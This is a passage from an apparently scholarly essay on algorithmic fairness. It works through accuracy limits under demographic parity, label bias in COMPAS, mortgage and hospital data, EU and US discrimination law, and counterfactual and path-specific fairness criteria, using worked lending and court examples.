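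Chouldechova also works out how unequal error rates affect sentences when a court punishes high-risk defendants more severely. Suppose the court gives low-risk defendants one year and high-risk defendants four, and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Black defendants who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 years, or about seven months, longer than white defendants who would not have reoffended, even if the risk score satisfies predictive parity.

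### A ceiling on accuracy under demographic parity

Under the earlier policy of 450 loans per group, the lender made 300 mistakes despite having a perfect score. Yeom and Tschantz prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable and calculate its minimum.

Take a group with base rate p and selection rate q. If the lender approves more people than would repay, the surplus approvals must be mistakes, and if it approves fewer, some of its refusals must be. Either way, it misclassifies at least |p − q| of the group. Demographic parity requires the same q in both groups, so the accuracy averaged over the two groups is at most

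1 − ½ (|p₁ − q| + |p₂ − q|)

The two distances from q can't add up to less than the distance between p₁ and p₂. The average accuracy is therefore at most

1 − ½ |p₁ − p₂|

For the lender this is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, which the 450-loan policy reaches.

Yeom and Tschantz average the two groups' accuracies because ordinary accuracy rewards a lender for neglecting a small group. Suppose group 1 had 9,000 applicants and group 2 had 1,000. A lender with a perfect score could approve 60% of each group and make all of its 300 mistakes in group 2. Its overall accuracy would be 97%, but its accuracy within group 2 would be only 70%.

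Demographic parity can lower a lender's accuracy even when that accuracy is already below the 85% ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't estimate how much a real lender would lose. The lender with equal error rates, for example, decides correctly for about 80% of each group. If it can use only its original decisions, it can reach parity with the fewest added mistakes by reversing 180 of its 560 approvals in group 1 at random. This adds about 129 mistakes and lowers its accuracy to about 74%. A lender with detailed scores could lose less accuracy by reversing its most doubtful approvals.

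A lender with perfect predictions satisfies equalized odds, so the criterion sets no upper limit on accuracy. Any loss of accuracy it causes comes from imperfect prediction and disappears as predictions improve. Demographic parity lowers accuracy even with perfect predictions when base rates differ.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured different losses from fairness constraints. In their 2016 credit study, Hardt and colleagues measured a lender's lost profit. For the courts, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that meeting common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), using an experiment on the COMPAS data. They also describe a 2023 study of mortgages by Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai.

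| | Hardt and colleagues | Zou and Khern-am-nuai | Cofone and Khern-am-nuai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 301,536 American credit scores, 2003 | American mortgage applications, 2019 | COMPAS records, with follow-up data on 6,216 people |
| Model | An existing credit score with new thresholds | A new model, constrained with the Fairlearn software | A new model, constrained with the Fairlearn software |
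| Label | 90 days late on any account | Whether the lender approved the application | Reoffending within two years, as recorded by arrests |
| Cost measure | Lender's profit | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Cost of demographic parity | 30% of maximum profit | About 3 percentage points | About 8 percentage points |

The losses in the bottom row are not comparable. The credit study weighted bad loans more heavily than missed good ones, so its 30% loss depends on those weights as well as on the number of mistakes.

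The mortgage study used the lender's past decisions as labels, so a false positive is an application that the model approved but the lender had turned down. Nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The constraint cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points and raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points for Black applicants and by about 2 for everyone else, and the false positive rate rose by 362%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that such false positives can be expensive for lenders, but the accuracy and false positive figures measure how far the new model departed from past lending, which may have little to do with losses on loans.

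For COMPAS, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that demographic parity lowered accuracy for Black individuals from 76% to 53%, and equalized odds lowered it from 74% to 69%. The main dataset contains COMPAS ratings but no record of who reoffended, so these percentages seem to measure how well the model reproduced the ratings. The 8-point figure in the table comes from their separate counts of correct and mistaken predictions about reoffending, which cover 1,244 people. (They define "positive" as high risk at one point and low risk at another, but these counts make sense only if it means low risk.)

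| | Black individuals (621) | Everyone else (623) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled low risk, no constraint | 403 (65%) | 541 (87%) |
| Labelled low risk, demographic parity | 607 (98%) | 614 (99%) |
| Mistakes, no constraint | 170 | 151 |
| Mistakes, demographic parity | 252 | 172 |

The constrained model achieved near-equal selection rates by labelling almost everyone low risk. It made 424 mistakes, only 17 fewer than if it had labelled everyone low risk. In this sample 58% of Black individuals and 71% of the others did not reoffend, so Yeom and Tschantz's ceiling on accuracy under demographic parity is 93%, far above the constrained model's 66%. Even moving 136 randomly chosen Black individuals from high risk to low risk would have equalized the selection rates with about 378 mistakes, for an accuracy of 70%. The experiment therefore overstates the loss of accuracy that demographic parity requires,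 even if every label is correct. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai don't make this argument.

Counting all mistakes equally also hides a large shift from wrongful high-risk labels to missed reoffenders. The constrained model labelled 190 more reoffenders low risk and wrongly labelled 87 fewer people high risk. This is an improvement only if a wrongful high-risk label is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a missed reoffender. Chouldechova cites estimates that point the other way, with a missed reoffender being 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a wrongful high-risk label.

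In the same data, the model constrained for equalized odds made 300 mistakes instead of 292, but it didn't achieve equalized odds. Among people who did not reoffend, the gap between the groups' rates of low-risk labels shrank from 17 points to 5. Among people who did, it shrank only from 26 points to 21. With eight more mistakes, the model therefore achieved only something close to equal opportunity.

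Cofone and Khern-am-nuai offer two arguments that the loss of accuracy is overstated. One, from Emily Black and colleagues, is that several models usually predict equally well, so a developer can often find one with a smaller disparity and the same accuracy. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because a real model is usually well below the highest possible accuracy, which leaves room to reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. But in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own experiment with COMPAS, accuracy fell as the gap in selection rates narrowed, so they didn't find such a model.

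In their main argument, they drop the assumption that the labels are correct. Courts care about crimes, but the data record arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a constraint that lowers accuracy about arrests may leave accuracy about crimes unchanged or improve it. They acknowledge that a constraint could also overcorrect. Their data contain no measure of crimes that didn't lead to an arrest, so the experiment can't show which of these happened.

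## Whether the true label can be trusted

The proofs about unequal base rates assume that the records are accurate. But a court trying to predict who will commit another crime has records only of whom the police arrested, and a lender's records include only the late payments that its clerks wrote down. People who object to a gap in recorded rates may think the record is wrong and the groups behave more alike than the recorded rates indicate. Or they may accept the record and object that an earlier injustice made the groups behave differently.

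Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, call errors in the record "measurement bias" and the effect of circumstances on what people become "life's bias". In an example they borrow from Reuben Binns, women appear to repay loans less reliably than men. The cause may be measurement bias, if the lenient clerks mentioned earlier let men pay late without noting it, or life's bias, if more women than men are single parents, who find it harder to keep up with payments.

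Suppose the file shows that 80% of men and 70% of women paid on time. If the real figure is 70% for both, and clerks missed a third of the men's late payments, logging every payment by computer would remove the gap. If the gap is real, the computer's records would still show it. Better measurement would therefore resolve the complaint about clerks but not the complaint about single mothers, which is about why they have less money and who should bear the cost.

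### The trait, the record and the decision

The usual way of describing the problem comes from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), which distinguishes what a decision maker would like to know, what it can observe, and what it decides. A college may want students with "grit", meaning perseverance towards a goal, but have only their answers to a survey. An employer may want someone who knows the job, but count years of experience instead.

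Friedler and colleagues wrote mainly about the information that goes into a decision. Yeom and Tschantz apply the same distinction to the outcome that a model predicts. The underlying trait, Y*, is what the decision maker cares about, and the label Y is the record that stands in for it. For example, a university wants students who will succeed but trains its model on who graduated within six years. Weerts and colleagues add the examples of an employer that trains a model on managers' appraisals and a hospital whose records miss more cases of a disease in groups that doctors have underdiagnosed.

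Because nobody observes Y* directly, anyone who reasons about it has to assume something. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get": the record matches the trait, apart from small errors. In the exact version that Yeom and Tschantz use, Y* = Y.
- "We're all equal": the groups have the same distribution of the trait, whatever the record shows. In the exact version, Y* is independent of G.

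Both hold if an accurate record shows no gap between the groups, and both fail if the record exaggerates a real gap.

A record can be inaccurate without being biased against a group. If a test's errors are random, ordinary statistical methods can deal with them. Friedler and colleagues use the term "structural bias" only for records that distort the differences between groups much more than the differences within them. They cite research suggesting that the verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students, so the same score may not indicate the same ability.

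Whether a record is wrong also depends on what Y* is meant to be. A pupil from a bad school may have a low exam mark that correctly reflects what she has learned. That mark is accurate if the college wants the applicants who know the most now, but too low if it wants those with the most innate potential. A college can therefore change whether a difference in marks counts as real or as measurement error by redefining what it is looking for.

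Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", on which the groups may differ but the college should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside the applicants' control. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues rightly object that this hides a moral question. First-year exams could disprove a college's claim that its applicants are equally prepared. But a college that knows they are unequally prepared and thinks it should ignore this owes everyone a moral argument, since exam results couldn't refute its view.

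### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz use Y* to define when a gap in decisions is too large. A procedure has disparity amplification if

|P(D = 1 | G = 1) − P(D = 1 | G = 2)| > |P(Y* = 1 | G = 1) − P(Y* = 1 | G = 2)|

The gap in selection rates exceeds the gap in the underlying trait. A procedure that judged the trait perfectly would make the two gaps equal, so accuracy can't justify a larger selection gap.

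They then ask which assumption supports which fairness test. An assumption supports a test only if, whenever the assumption holds, every procedure that passes the test is free of amplification and every procedure with D = Y* passes. If the first condition fails, the test is too lax, and if the second fails, it is too strict.

Demographic parity is never too lax, because it requires a selection gap of zero, which can't exceed the gap in Y*. If the groups are equal in Y*, it isn't too strict either, since a perfect procedure would select the same share of each. The assumption that "we're all equal" therefore supports demographic parity. If the groups do differ in Y*, parity rules out the perfect procedure and limits accuracy as described earlier, except that accuracy is now measured against Y*.

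Equalized odds needs the other assumption, that the record is accurate. As shown earlier, the selection gap of a procedure that satisfies equalized odds can't exceed the gap in recorded base rates. If the record is accurate, that recorded gap is the real one, and a perfect procedure satisfies the criterion because D = Y* = Y. If the record is inaccurate, the selection gap may exceed the real gap.

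For example, suppose a court has two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 300 in each group will reoffend. Police records are correct for group 1. For group 2, they list all 300 reoffenders plus 150 people whom the police wrongly arrested. A model predicts the records perfectly, and the court labels as high risk everyone the model predicts will be arrested.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend (Y*) | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
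| Recorded as reoffending (Y) | 300 (30%) | 450 (45%) |
| Labelled high risk | 300 (30%) | 450 (45%) |
| Mistakes when checked against the record | 0 | 0 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 0% | 21% |

The model satisfies equalized odds, so an auditor who trusts the records will find nothing wrong. But it labels 70% of one group and 55% of the other low risk, even though the two groups behave identically. An auditor who ignores the records and compares these shares will find a ratio of 79%, which narrowly fails the four-fifths rule.

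A less accurate model produces a smaller gap. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, both measured against the record, it would label 38% of one group and 47% of the other high risk, a gap of 9 points. But any model that satisfies equalized odds and predicts these records better than chance will amplify the disparity.

The same records could also arise if 600 people in each group reoffend and the police catch half of them in group 1 and three-quarters in group 2. Then nobody is wrongly labelled high-risk, but half of group 1's reoffenders are missed, compared with a quarter of group 2's. The gap in decisions is still 15 points, and the groups still reoffend at the same rate. But the remedy would be quite different, and the court can't tell from its files which explanation is true.

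Demographic parity would close the gap in either case, but it wouldn't determine whom the court should label. In the version with wrongful arrests, suppose the court keeps 300 of group 2's 450 high-risk labels, chosen at random. About 200 would go to people who will reoffend and 100 to people who won't. Fifty fewer people would be wrongly labeled, but the court would miss 100 reoffenders, so its mistakes in group 2 would rise from 150 to 200. The court would need a better record to identify the 300 people who will reoffend.

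Neither predictive parity nor calibration reliably prevents amplification, even when the record is accurate. In one version of Yeom and Tschantz's example for calibration, half of each group has the trait. Everyone in group 1 gets a score of 50%, while 98% of group 2 get 51% and the rest get 0%. These scores are calibrated in both groups, but a lender that approves everyone above 50.5% will approve 98% of group 2 and nobody in group 1.

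Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge a weakness in the definition. Like demographic parity, it limits how many people a lender selects from each group but not which ones. In the running example, the lender could satisfy the definition by approving 600 people from group 1 and 300 from group 2 by lottery.

The lottery fails their stricter definition. For a yes-or-no trait, the selection gap can be at most the gap in the trait multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, calculated for both groups together. The lottery approves 450 of the 900 people who would repay (50%) and 450 of the 1,100 who would default (41%), so its gap can be at most 0.09 × 30, or about 3 points. Its actual gap is 30 points.

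### Between the two assumptions

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption holds exactly in practice, so they propose a range of assumptions between them:

gap in Y* = α × gap in Y

α is the share of the recorded gap that is real. The groups are equal if α = 0, and the recorded gap is the right size if α = 1, although the record may still list the wrong people. For each value of α, the test described earlier allows a selection gap of at most α times the recorded gap.

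Suppose that group 2 in the court example really does reoffend more often, at a rate of 36% against 30% for the other group. The recorded gap is 15 percentage points and the real gap is 6, so α is 0.4, and the share of people the court labels high risk may differ between the groups by at most 6 percentage points.

If the court guesses α too low, it loses accuracy. A court that uses α′ when the true value is α can have an average accuracy of at most

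1 − ½ × (α − α′) × recorded gap

With α′ = 0, this is 1 − ½ × 0.4 × 0.15, or 97%. If the court guesses too high, it may amplify the disparity. With α′ = 1, the test permits a gap of 15 points, 9 more than the real difference. A court that is more concerned about amplifying the disparity has a reason to choose a low value, though this can reduce accuracy more when the recorded gap is larger.

The formula can't account for a real gap that is missing from the record. Suppose 80% of women and 70% of men pay on time, but the clerks overlook enough of the men's late payments to make both figures 80%. The recorded gap is zero, so the formula puts the real gap at zero for any α, and the test requires equal approval rates even though women are more likely to pay on time. An α between 0 and 1 suits cases like arrests, where people suspect that the record exaggerates the gap, but someone has to check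 that the suspected error is exaggeration rather than understatement.

Yeom and Tschantz see all these tests as diagnostics. They offer no algorithm for removing disparity amplification because they think it would treat the symptom. They would rather a failed test led someone to look for bad data or missing features.

### Evidence that labels mislead

α can't be estimated from the records alone, because it describes how they relate to a trait they don't include. The most useful evidence comes from studies that hold the trait fixed and check whether the record still differs between groups.

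Wachter and colleagues cite an American experiment of this kind. Science faculty assessed identical applications for a laboratory manager job, some under a man's name and some under a woman's. They rated the women as less competent and offered them lower salaries. This difference must have come from the assessors, and a model trained on such ratings would learn to copy it.

Wachter and colleagues also report that British police were nine times as likely to stop and search Black people as white people, and three times as likely to arrest them. These figures are weaker evidence that arrests are an inaccurate measure of crime, because they don't compare people who behaved in the same way. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same crime.

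The best-known study of label bias, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, so they could compare the scores with both cost and health.

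The algorithm predicted cost well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker, with 26% more chronic conditions at the score that qualified patients automatically for the programme. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, so cost understated their needs. The researchers estimated that without this disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

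Cost was the wrong label only because the hospitals wanted to know about need; the bills themselves were presumably correct. An auditor who tested calibration against recorded cost would have passed the algorithm. The researchers then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. When they replaced total cost with the number of active chronic conditions, the Black share of the highest-scoring patients rose from 14% to 27%.

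This is strong evidence because the researchers could compare the first measure of health with a second. The second measure, a count of chronic conditions, includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, so if doctors underdiagnose Black patients, as in Weerts and colleagues' hypothetical hospital, the study understated the problem. Courts rarely have even an imperfect second measure, because few can find out about crimes that never led to an arrest.

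### When injustice justifies equal selection rates

A better label helped the patients in Obermeyer's study but would not help the single mothers in Binns's example. Hertweck and colleagues ask whether demographic parity is the right response when the label is accurate but reflects an unjust history.

They start from a rule they find implicit in Friedler and colleagues' paper, that one should enforce parity if and only if the record is biased and the groups are equal in Y*. They think the best moral reason for this rule is responsibility. A woman has no control over how a clerk records her payments, so she shouldn't lose a loan because of it. But she may have had no more control over the circumstances that left her short of money, so if responsibility is a good reason for parity in the first case, it seems to be one in the second.

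Hertweck and colleagues extend the rule by considering people's potential at birth as well as their actual abilities. Two groups may have equal potential and still differ in Y* because of what happened to them after birth (life's bias). Under the extended rule, parity is right if and only if the groups had equal potential and either the record is biased or life's bias was unjust.

Philosophers disagree about which influences are unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust unless they result from choices for which people are responsible. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that reflect natural talent, provided that social class at birth doesn't shape them and that the institutions producing them benefit the worst off as much as possible. Some philosophers think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children commit no injustice, even if the custom is more common in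 one culture and its children end up ahead. On that view, the resulting gap is not a reason to require parity. People can therefore agree on all the facts about a gap and still disagree about whether to correct it.

Hertweck and colleagues then argue against their own extended rule, with one counterexample for each direction.

In the first example, every fetus starts with the same risk of a painful disorder that greatly shortens life. Discrimination has left mothers in the green group poorer than those in the orange group, and more green mothers live near factories whose pollution raises the risk. Doctors can predict the disorder perfectly and prevent it with a treatment before birth, but the treatment gives the child monthly migraines. Suppose that of 1,000 fetuses in each group, 30 green ones and 10 orange ones would develop the disorder without treatment. Doctors who treat only those fetuses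 treat 30 in the green group and 10 in the orange group. To treat equal numbers, they would have to leave 20 green children with the disorder, give 20 healthy orange children migraines, or do some of each.

Potential was equal and the history was unjust, so the extended rule calls for parity, even though parity would harm someone without helping anyone. Hertweck and colleagues stress that each person, considered separately, does best under the accurate predictions. Their argument therefore differs from the familiar one about total welfare, which might require some people to lose so that others gain. It is convincing. The green mothers have a serious complaint, but it is about discrimination and pollution, which equal treatment rates would not address. Hertweck and Heitz later drew on this example for their condition that parity must not harm the group that is already worse off.

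The other example is a flood in which a rescue service uses drones to find people. A drone is more likely to save someone in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so the service sends most of them to the city. Most city residents are orange and most suburban residents are green, so an orange resident is ten times as likely to survive as a green one. Nobody forced the groups to live apart; a mild preference for neighbours from one's own group is enough to separate them over time. Hertweck and colleagues think the service should still move towards equal rescue rates, because everyone needs rescuing equally and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb. They would balance this against the number of lives saved.

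They admit that this example is less robust, and it may support something other than parity between groups. If the reason is that each person has an equal claim to rescue, it concerns people in the suburbs, whatever their colour. A service could equalize the green and orange rates by searching the city for its few green residents and leaving people in the suburbs to drown. That would satisfy demographic parity but ignore the equal claim of people in the suburbs to be rescued.

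Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the cause of a gap can't settle the matter alone, and that it also matters how the decision affects the people who receive it. They reject the objection that their medical case is special because the treatment harms those who don't need it. Many other disputed decisions can also harm some recipients, including loans and admission to a university that is too demanding for the student.

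### The argument from European law

Wachter and colleagues argue that European Union law gives organisations a reason to question the label. They criticise bias-preserving metrics, the criteria, such as equalized odds, that a perfect predictor of the label always satisfies.

Wachter and colleagues read EU non-discrimination law as aiming at substantive equality, which means taking account of the historical disadvantages people bring with them, so that everyone competes from the same starting point. Formal equality, by contrast, means applying the same rules to everyone. They point to the law's ban on indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, regardless of intent. A minimum height for a job, for example, excludes more women than men.

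In a case of indirect discrimination, the claimant first has to show that the rule disadvantages her group. The burden of proof then shifts to the organisation, which can dispute the disadvantage or justify the rule by showing that it was a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. For example, a fire service can defend physical requirements on grounds of safety, even if fewer women meet them.

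Wachter and colleagues think bias preserving metrics weaken an organisation's position at both stages of a discrimination claim. An accurate model that satisfies such a metric will often reproduce the disparities in its training data, so the claimant may need to show only that unjustified disparities have existed in that field, which is easier than gathering evidence about the model. To justify the result, the organisation must then show that no less intrusive means would have achieved its aim. This defence could fail if a court accepted Wachter and colleagues' suggestion that criteria such as conditional demographic parity are less intrusive because they let the organisation choose which differences to accept.

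They also cite a 2007 case before the European Court of Human Rights about Czech schools that used standardised tests to place children in special schools. Roma children made up 50% to 90% of some classes in the special schools, although Roma were about 2% of the population. A school that treated the test results as the true label could have found its placements perfectly accurate.

They say that using bias preserving metrics to make decisions remains legal in the EU but creates an avoidable legal risk. They accept these metrics for testing and debugging, for labels that someone can establish exactly, such as a biopsy result, and for disparities that already have a legal justification. They also accept them in legal systems that aim only at formal equality. An organisation that switches to another metric must still justify any remaining disparity. Whether private companies have a positive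 duty to promote substantive equality is an open question, and courts will ultimately decide all of these questions.

The argument's first step seems hasty, because neither a history of disparity in lending nor the developers' choice of metric establishes that a particular lender's model disadvantages anyone. As shown earlier, a lender that approves everyone satisfies equalized odds, and an imperfect model that satisfies it usually has a smaller gap between groups than the record does. A claimant would do better to obtain the model's selection rates.

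The argument about necessity is stronger when the label is accurate. An employer that trains a model on biased appraisals can hardly claim that it needs to reproduce them, because they are a poor guide to who will do the job well. Under British guidance that Wachter and colleagues quote, an alternative must meet the organisation's aim "without too much difficulty". Equal selection rates would force even the perfect lender in the running example to make mistakes, so if its records are accurate, it could reasonably say that equal rates don't meet its aim.

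The fire service example in Wachter and colleagues' paper seems to be a case in which a bias preserving metric is the less intrusive choice under EU law, though they find such a case hard to imagine. If safety justifies a strength requirement, the natural test is whether equally strong men and women are equally likely to get the job. That test is equalized odds when the label accurately records who is strong enough.

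## Criteria that depend on intention or causes

An auditor can compute most of the criteria discussed so far from a table of decisions, groups and labels, sometimes with a column for income or department added. Some critics think that no such table can settle whether a lender is fair. Ben Green and Lily Hu raised this objection in 2018, during the debate over COMPAS. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought that people who call a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness are "mistaking the map for the territory". Hardt and his co-authors, who had proposed a statistical criterion, had already proved that such tables leave something out.

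### Two lenders with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint distribution of scores or decisions, labels and groups. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all oblivious. They prove that no oblivious test can distinguish the two invented lenders mentioned earlier, one that seems to profile its applicants and one that looks only at income.

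In the first lender's population, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group 2 would repay. The lender has each applicant's financial record, expressed as a number. In both groups, this number averages 1 among people who would repay and −1 among people who would default, with a standard deviation of 1. The lender also knows each applicant's home language, which reveals their group. Its most accurate score is the record plus 1 for group 1 and the record minus 1 for group 2. An applicant with a record of 0.5 therefore has an estimated 95% chance of repaying if they are in group 1, but 27% if they are in group 2.

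The second lender uses only income, again expressed as a number. Someone with income x repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), whatever their group. Incomes are higher in group 1, but two applicants with the same income always get the same score.

A short calculation shows why the numbers match. For the first lender, the odds of repayment before it looks at the record are e² in group 1 and e^(−2) in group 2. A record of r multiplies these odds by e^(2r), so an applicant with a total score of s has odds of e^(2s). Those are also the odds for an applicant to the second lender with an income of s. Hardt and colleagues then choose the incomes in each group to have the same distribution as the first lender's scores. If both lenders approve everyone who is more likely than not to repay, an auditor finds these figures for either one:

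| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 88% | 12% |
| Selection rate | 92% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2% |
| Precision | 94% | 75% |

Both lenders get the same result on every oblivious test, so combining several tests doesn't distinguish them. Seeing the applicants' files may not be enough either. Suppose the files list language, record and income, and income always equals the record plus or minus 1. Hardt and colleagues point out that the data then fit both causal explanations, so an auditor has to know what the columns mean or make an assumption about which variables cause which.

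Whether the two lenders deserve different verdicts is a moral question that the proof doesn't settle. Someone who thinks unequal error rates are unfair in themselves could condemn both. But anyone who thinks the first lender commits a wrong that the second doesn't will need a criterion that uses more than the table.

### Deciding because of group membership

One possible criterion is intention, or whether the lender takes group membership as a reason for its decisions. It can do this in several ways. It may refuse members of group 2 because it dislikes them. It may have nothing against them but treat membership as evidence that they will default. Or it may adopt a neutral-looking rule, such as a minimum number of years at the current address, because it knows the rule will keep group 2 out.

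A lender might instead adopt the same address rule to reduce defaults, foreseeing but not intending its effect on group 2. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs at a time when nearly all veterans were men. The Court upheld the policy because the state had not chosen it even partly "because of" its effect on women, rather than "in spite of" it. To distinguish the two motives, one can ask whether the decision maker would have kept the rule if it had excluded the other group instead.

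Accuracy doesn't rule out a bad motive. As described earlier, a lender that wants few customers from group 2 might choose the perfectly accurate policy because it means refusing 70% of them. A neutral lender using that policy would refuse the same people. One reason the motive could still matter is that the hostile lender would use the policy only while it kept group 2's approvals low. If group 2's base rate rose to 60%, the neutral lender would approve 600 of the group's members, while the hostile lender would look for another rule.

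A decision maker can also rely on group membership without hostility and with sound statistics. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since many women do not outlive the average man.

A gap that nobody intended may still be wrong. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. But few people would object to the fire service's strength requirement, discussed earlier, if the work demands that strength. The cases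 differ in whether the employer had a good reason for the rule, which cannot be determined from the size of the gap or the lack of discriminatory intent.

Philosophers disagree about how much motives matter. Deborah Hellman, in her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that it can demean them whatever the decision maker intended. On her view, searching for intent is mostly a distraction. Intent is still useful for predicting what a decision maker will do next.

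### Evidence of a motive

Courts can't observe motives directly, so they infer them from circumstances. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed several kinds of evidence, including the unequal effect itself, the history behind the decision, the events leading up to it, and departures from the usual procedure. The Court found the evidence in that case too weak to infer a discriminatory purpose.

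The Duke Power case shows how such evidence can conflict with a court's finding. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion mentioned earlier, reports that the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new written test on the day the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect. The timing seems to be better evidence of intent than any pass rate.

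Statistics can provide much of the evidence when an employer makes many decisions. In a suit over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, a claimant may establish a preliminary case with statistics and the experiences of individual employees. But a large sample rules out only chance as the cause of a disparity. The perfect lender's rates of 60% and 30% could hardly be a coincidence, but the groups' different base rates provide an innocent explanation.

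Refusing a harmless alternative is stronger evidence of intent. If an employer learns of another test that works just as well, costs no more and excludes fewer members of a group, but insists on keeping the old one, its stated reason starts to look like a pretext. The employer may instead be acting out of ignorance or inertia, so the inference is stronger when someone has shown it the alternative.

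### Models without motives

Criteria that depend on intention apply to the people who build or use a statistical model, because the model itself has no intentions. A developer might choose a label because it disadvantages a group, and a manager might keep a model after learning that it disadvantages a group. Under the *Feeney* standard, the manager's knowledge alone does not establish intent, because a person can know about an effect without wanting it.

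A model can still make the same decisions as a prejudiced person. If a developer trains a model on the first lender's data to maximize only accuracy, it will learn to use the language spoken at home to give group 2 lower scores, even though nobody planned this. It seems clearer to say that the model's output depends on group membership than to say that the model discriminates intentionally.

In Hardt and colleagues' first case, language is only a stand-in for the group, because it adds nothing to the prediction of repayment once the lender knows the group. Income, in the second case, also predicts repayment within each group. Many real features, such as a postcode, probably both reveal the group and help predict the label within it. Separating these two roles requires some account of why each feature predicts the label.

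### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017, proposed such an account. To work out whether an applicant would have got the same decision as a member of the other group, an analyst draws a diagram in which each arrow means that one thing influences another:

```
Group (G) ---------+             +--> Decision (D)
                   |             |
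                   +--> Income --+
                   |             |
Earning power (U) -+             +--> Repayment (Y)
```

Earning power is what someone would be paid without discrimination, and it doesn't depend on group. Assume that employers pay members of group 2 $10,000 a year less than equally capable members of group 1, and that the lender approves anyone with an income of at least $42,000. It refuses an applicant from group 2 who earns $35,000. The analyst then works out what would have happened in three steps:

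1. Infer her earning power from what she earns: $35,000 + $10,000 = $45,000.
2. Change her group to group 1 and leave her earning power alone.
3. Recalculate everything downstream. Her income is now $45,000, so the lender approves her.

The decision changes, so the lender fails, even though it never asked about her group. It could pass by judging earning power instead, which means approving members of group 2 at $32,000 or more. Kusner and colleagues show that any rule passes if it uses only things that group membership doesn't influence.

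If earning power has the same distribution in both groups, a lender that judges applicants by it will also have equal selection rates. In that case, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, but the reverse is not true. A lender that approved the better-paid half of group 1 and the worse-paid half of group 2 would have equal selection rates, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

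The drawbacks resemble those of demographic parity. Repayment depends on borrowers' actual income, so someone in group 2 with $32,000 may struggle with the loan as much as someone in group 1 with $32,000. The lender would be compensating for what employers did, partly by issuing loans that are not repaid.

Whether the lender's rule passes also depends on the diagram. Group 2 may earn less because more of its members come from a poor region, where people of both groups earn $10,000 less. Changing the applicant's group but not her region would then leave her income at $35,000, and the rule would pass. If the lender has no record of region, its data may look the same under either diagram.

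### Fair and unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness counts every way in which group membership affects a decision. Razieh Nabi, Ilya Shpitser, Silvia Chiappa and others have developed path-specific versions that count only some of them. The analyst marks each causal path from group membership to the decision as fair or unfair and changes group membership only along the unfair paths.

Suppose that $6,000 of the $10,000 gap in the example comes from underpayment and $4,000 from part-time work, which is more common in group 2. An analyst who objects only to the underpayment would adjust the applicant's income to $41,000, and the lender would still have refused her. An analyst who thinks that a lack of childcare forces people into part-time work would consider both paths unfair and adjust the applicant's income to $45,000, so her complaint would succeed. Both analysts use the same mathematics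 but disagree about whether part-time work is a free choice.

Berkeley's admissions have the same structure. Sex might affect admission directly, through the attitudes of the people who decide, or indirectly, through the applicant's choice of department. Comparing men and women within departments is meant to isolate the direct effect. This can fail if something else, such as living in the state, affects both where people apply and who gets in. Men and women who apply to the same department may then differ in that other factor, which can create a gap when sex has no direct effect or hide a direct effect that exists.

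### Matched pairs

Beigang proposes testing equalized odds and predictive parity on matched pairs, as mentioned in the discussion of error rates. Matching is another tool from causal research.

The auditor can apply this to the lender that approves only the upper income band. Group 1 has 800 people in the upper band and 200 in the lower, and group 2 has the reverse, so the auditor can form 200 pairs in each band. Each group then has 400 people in the matched sample, of whom 140 + 40 = 180 would repay.

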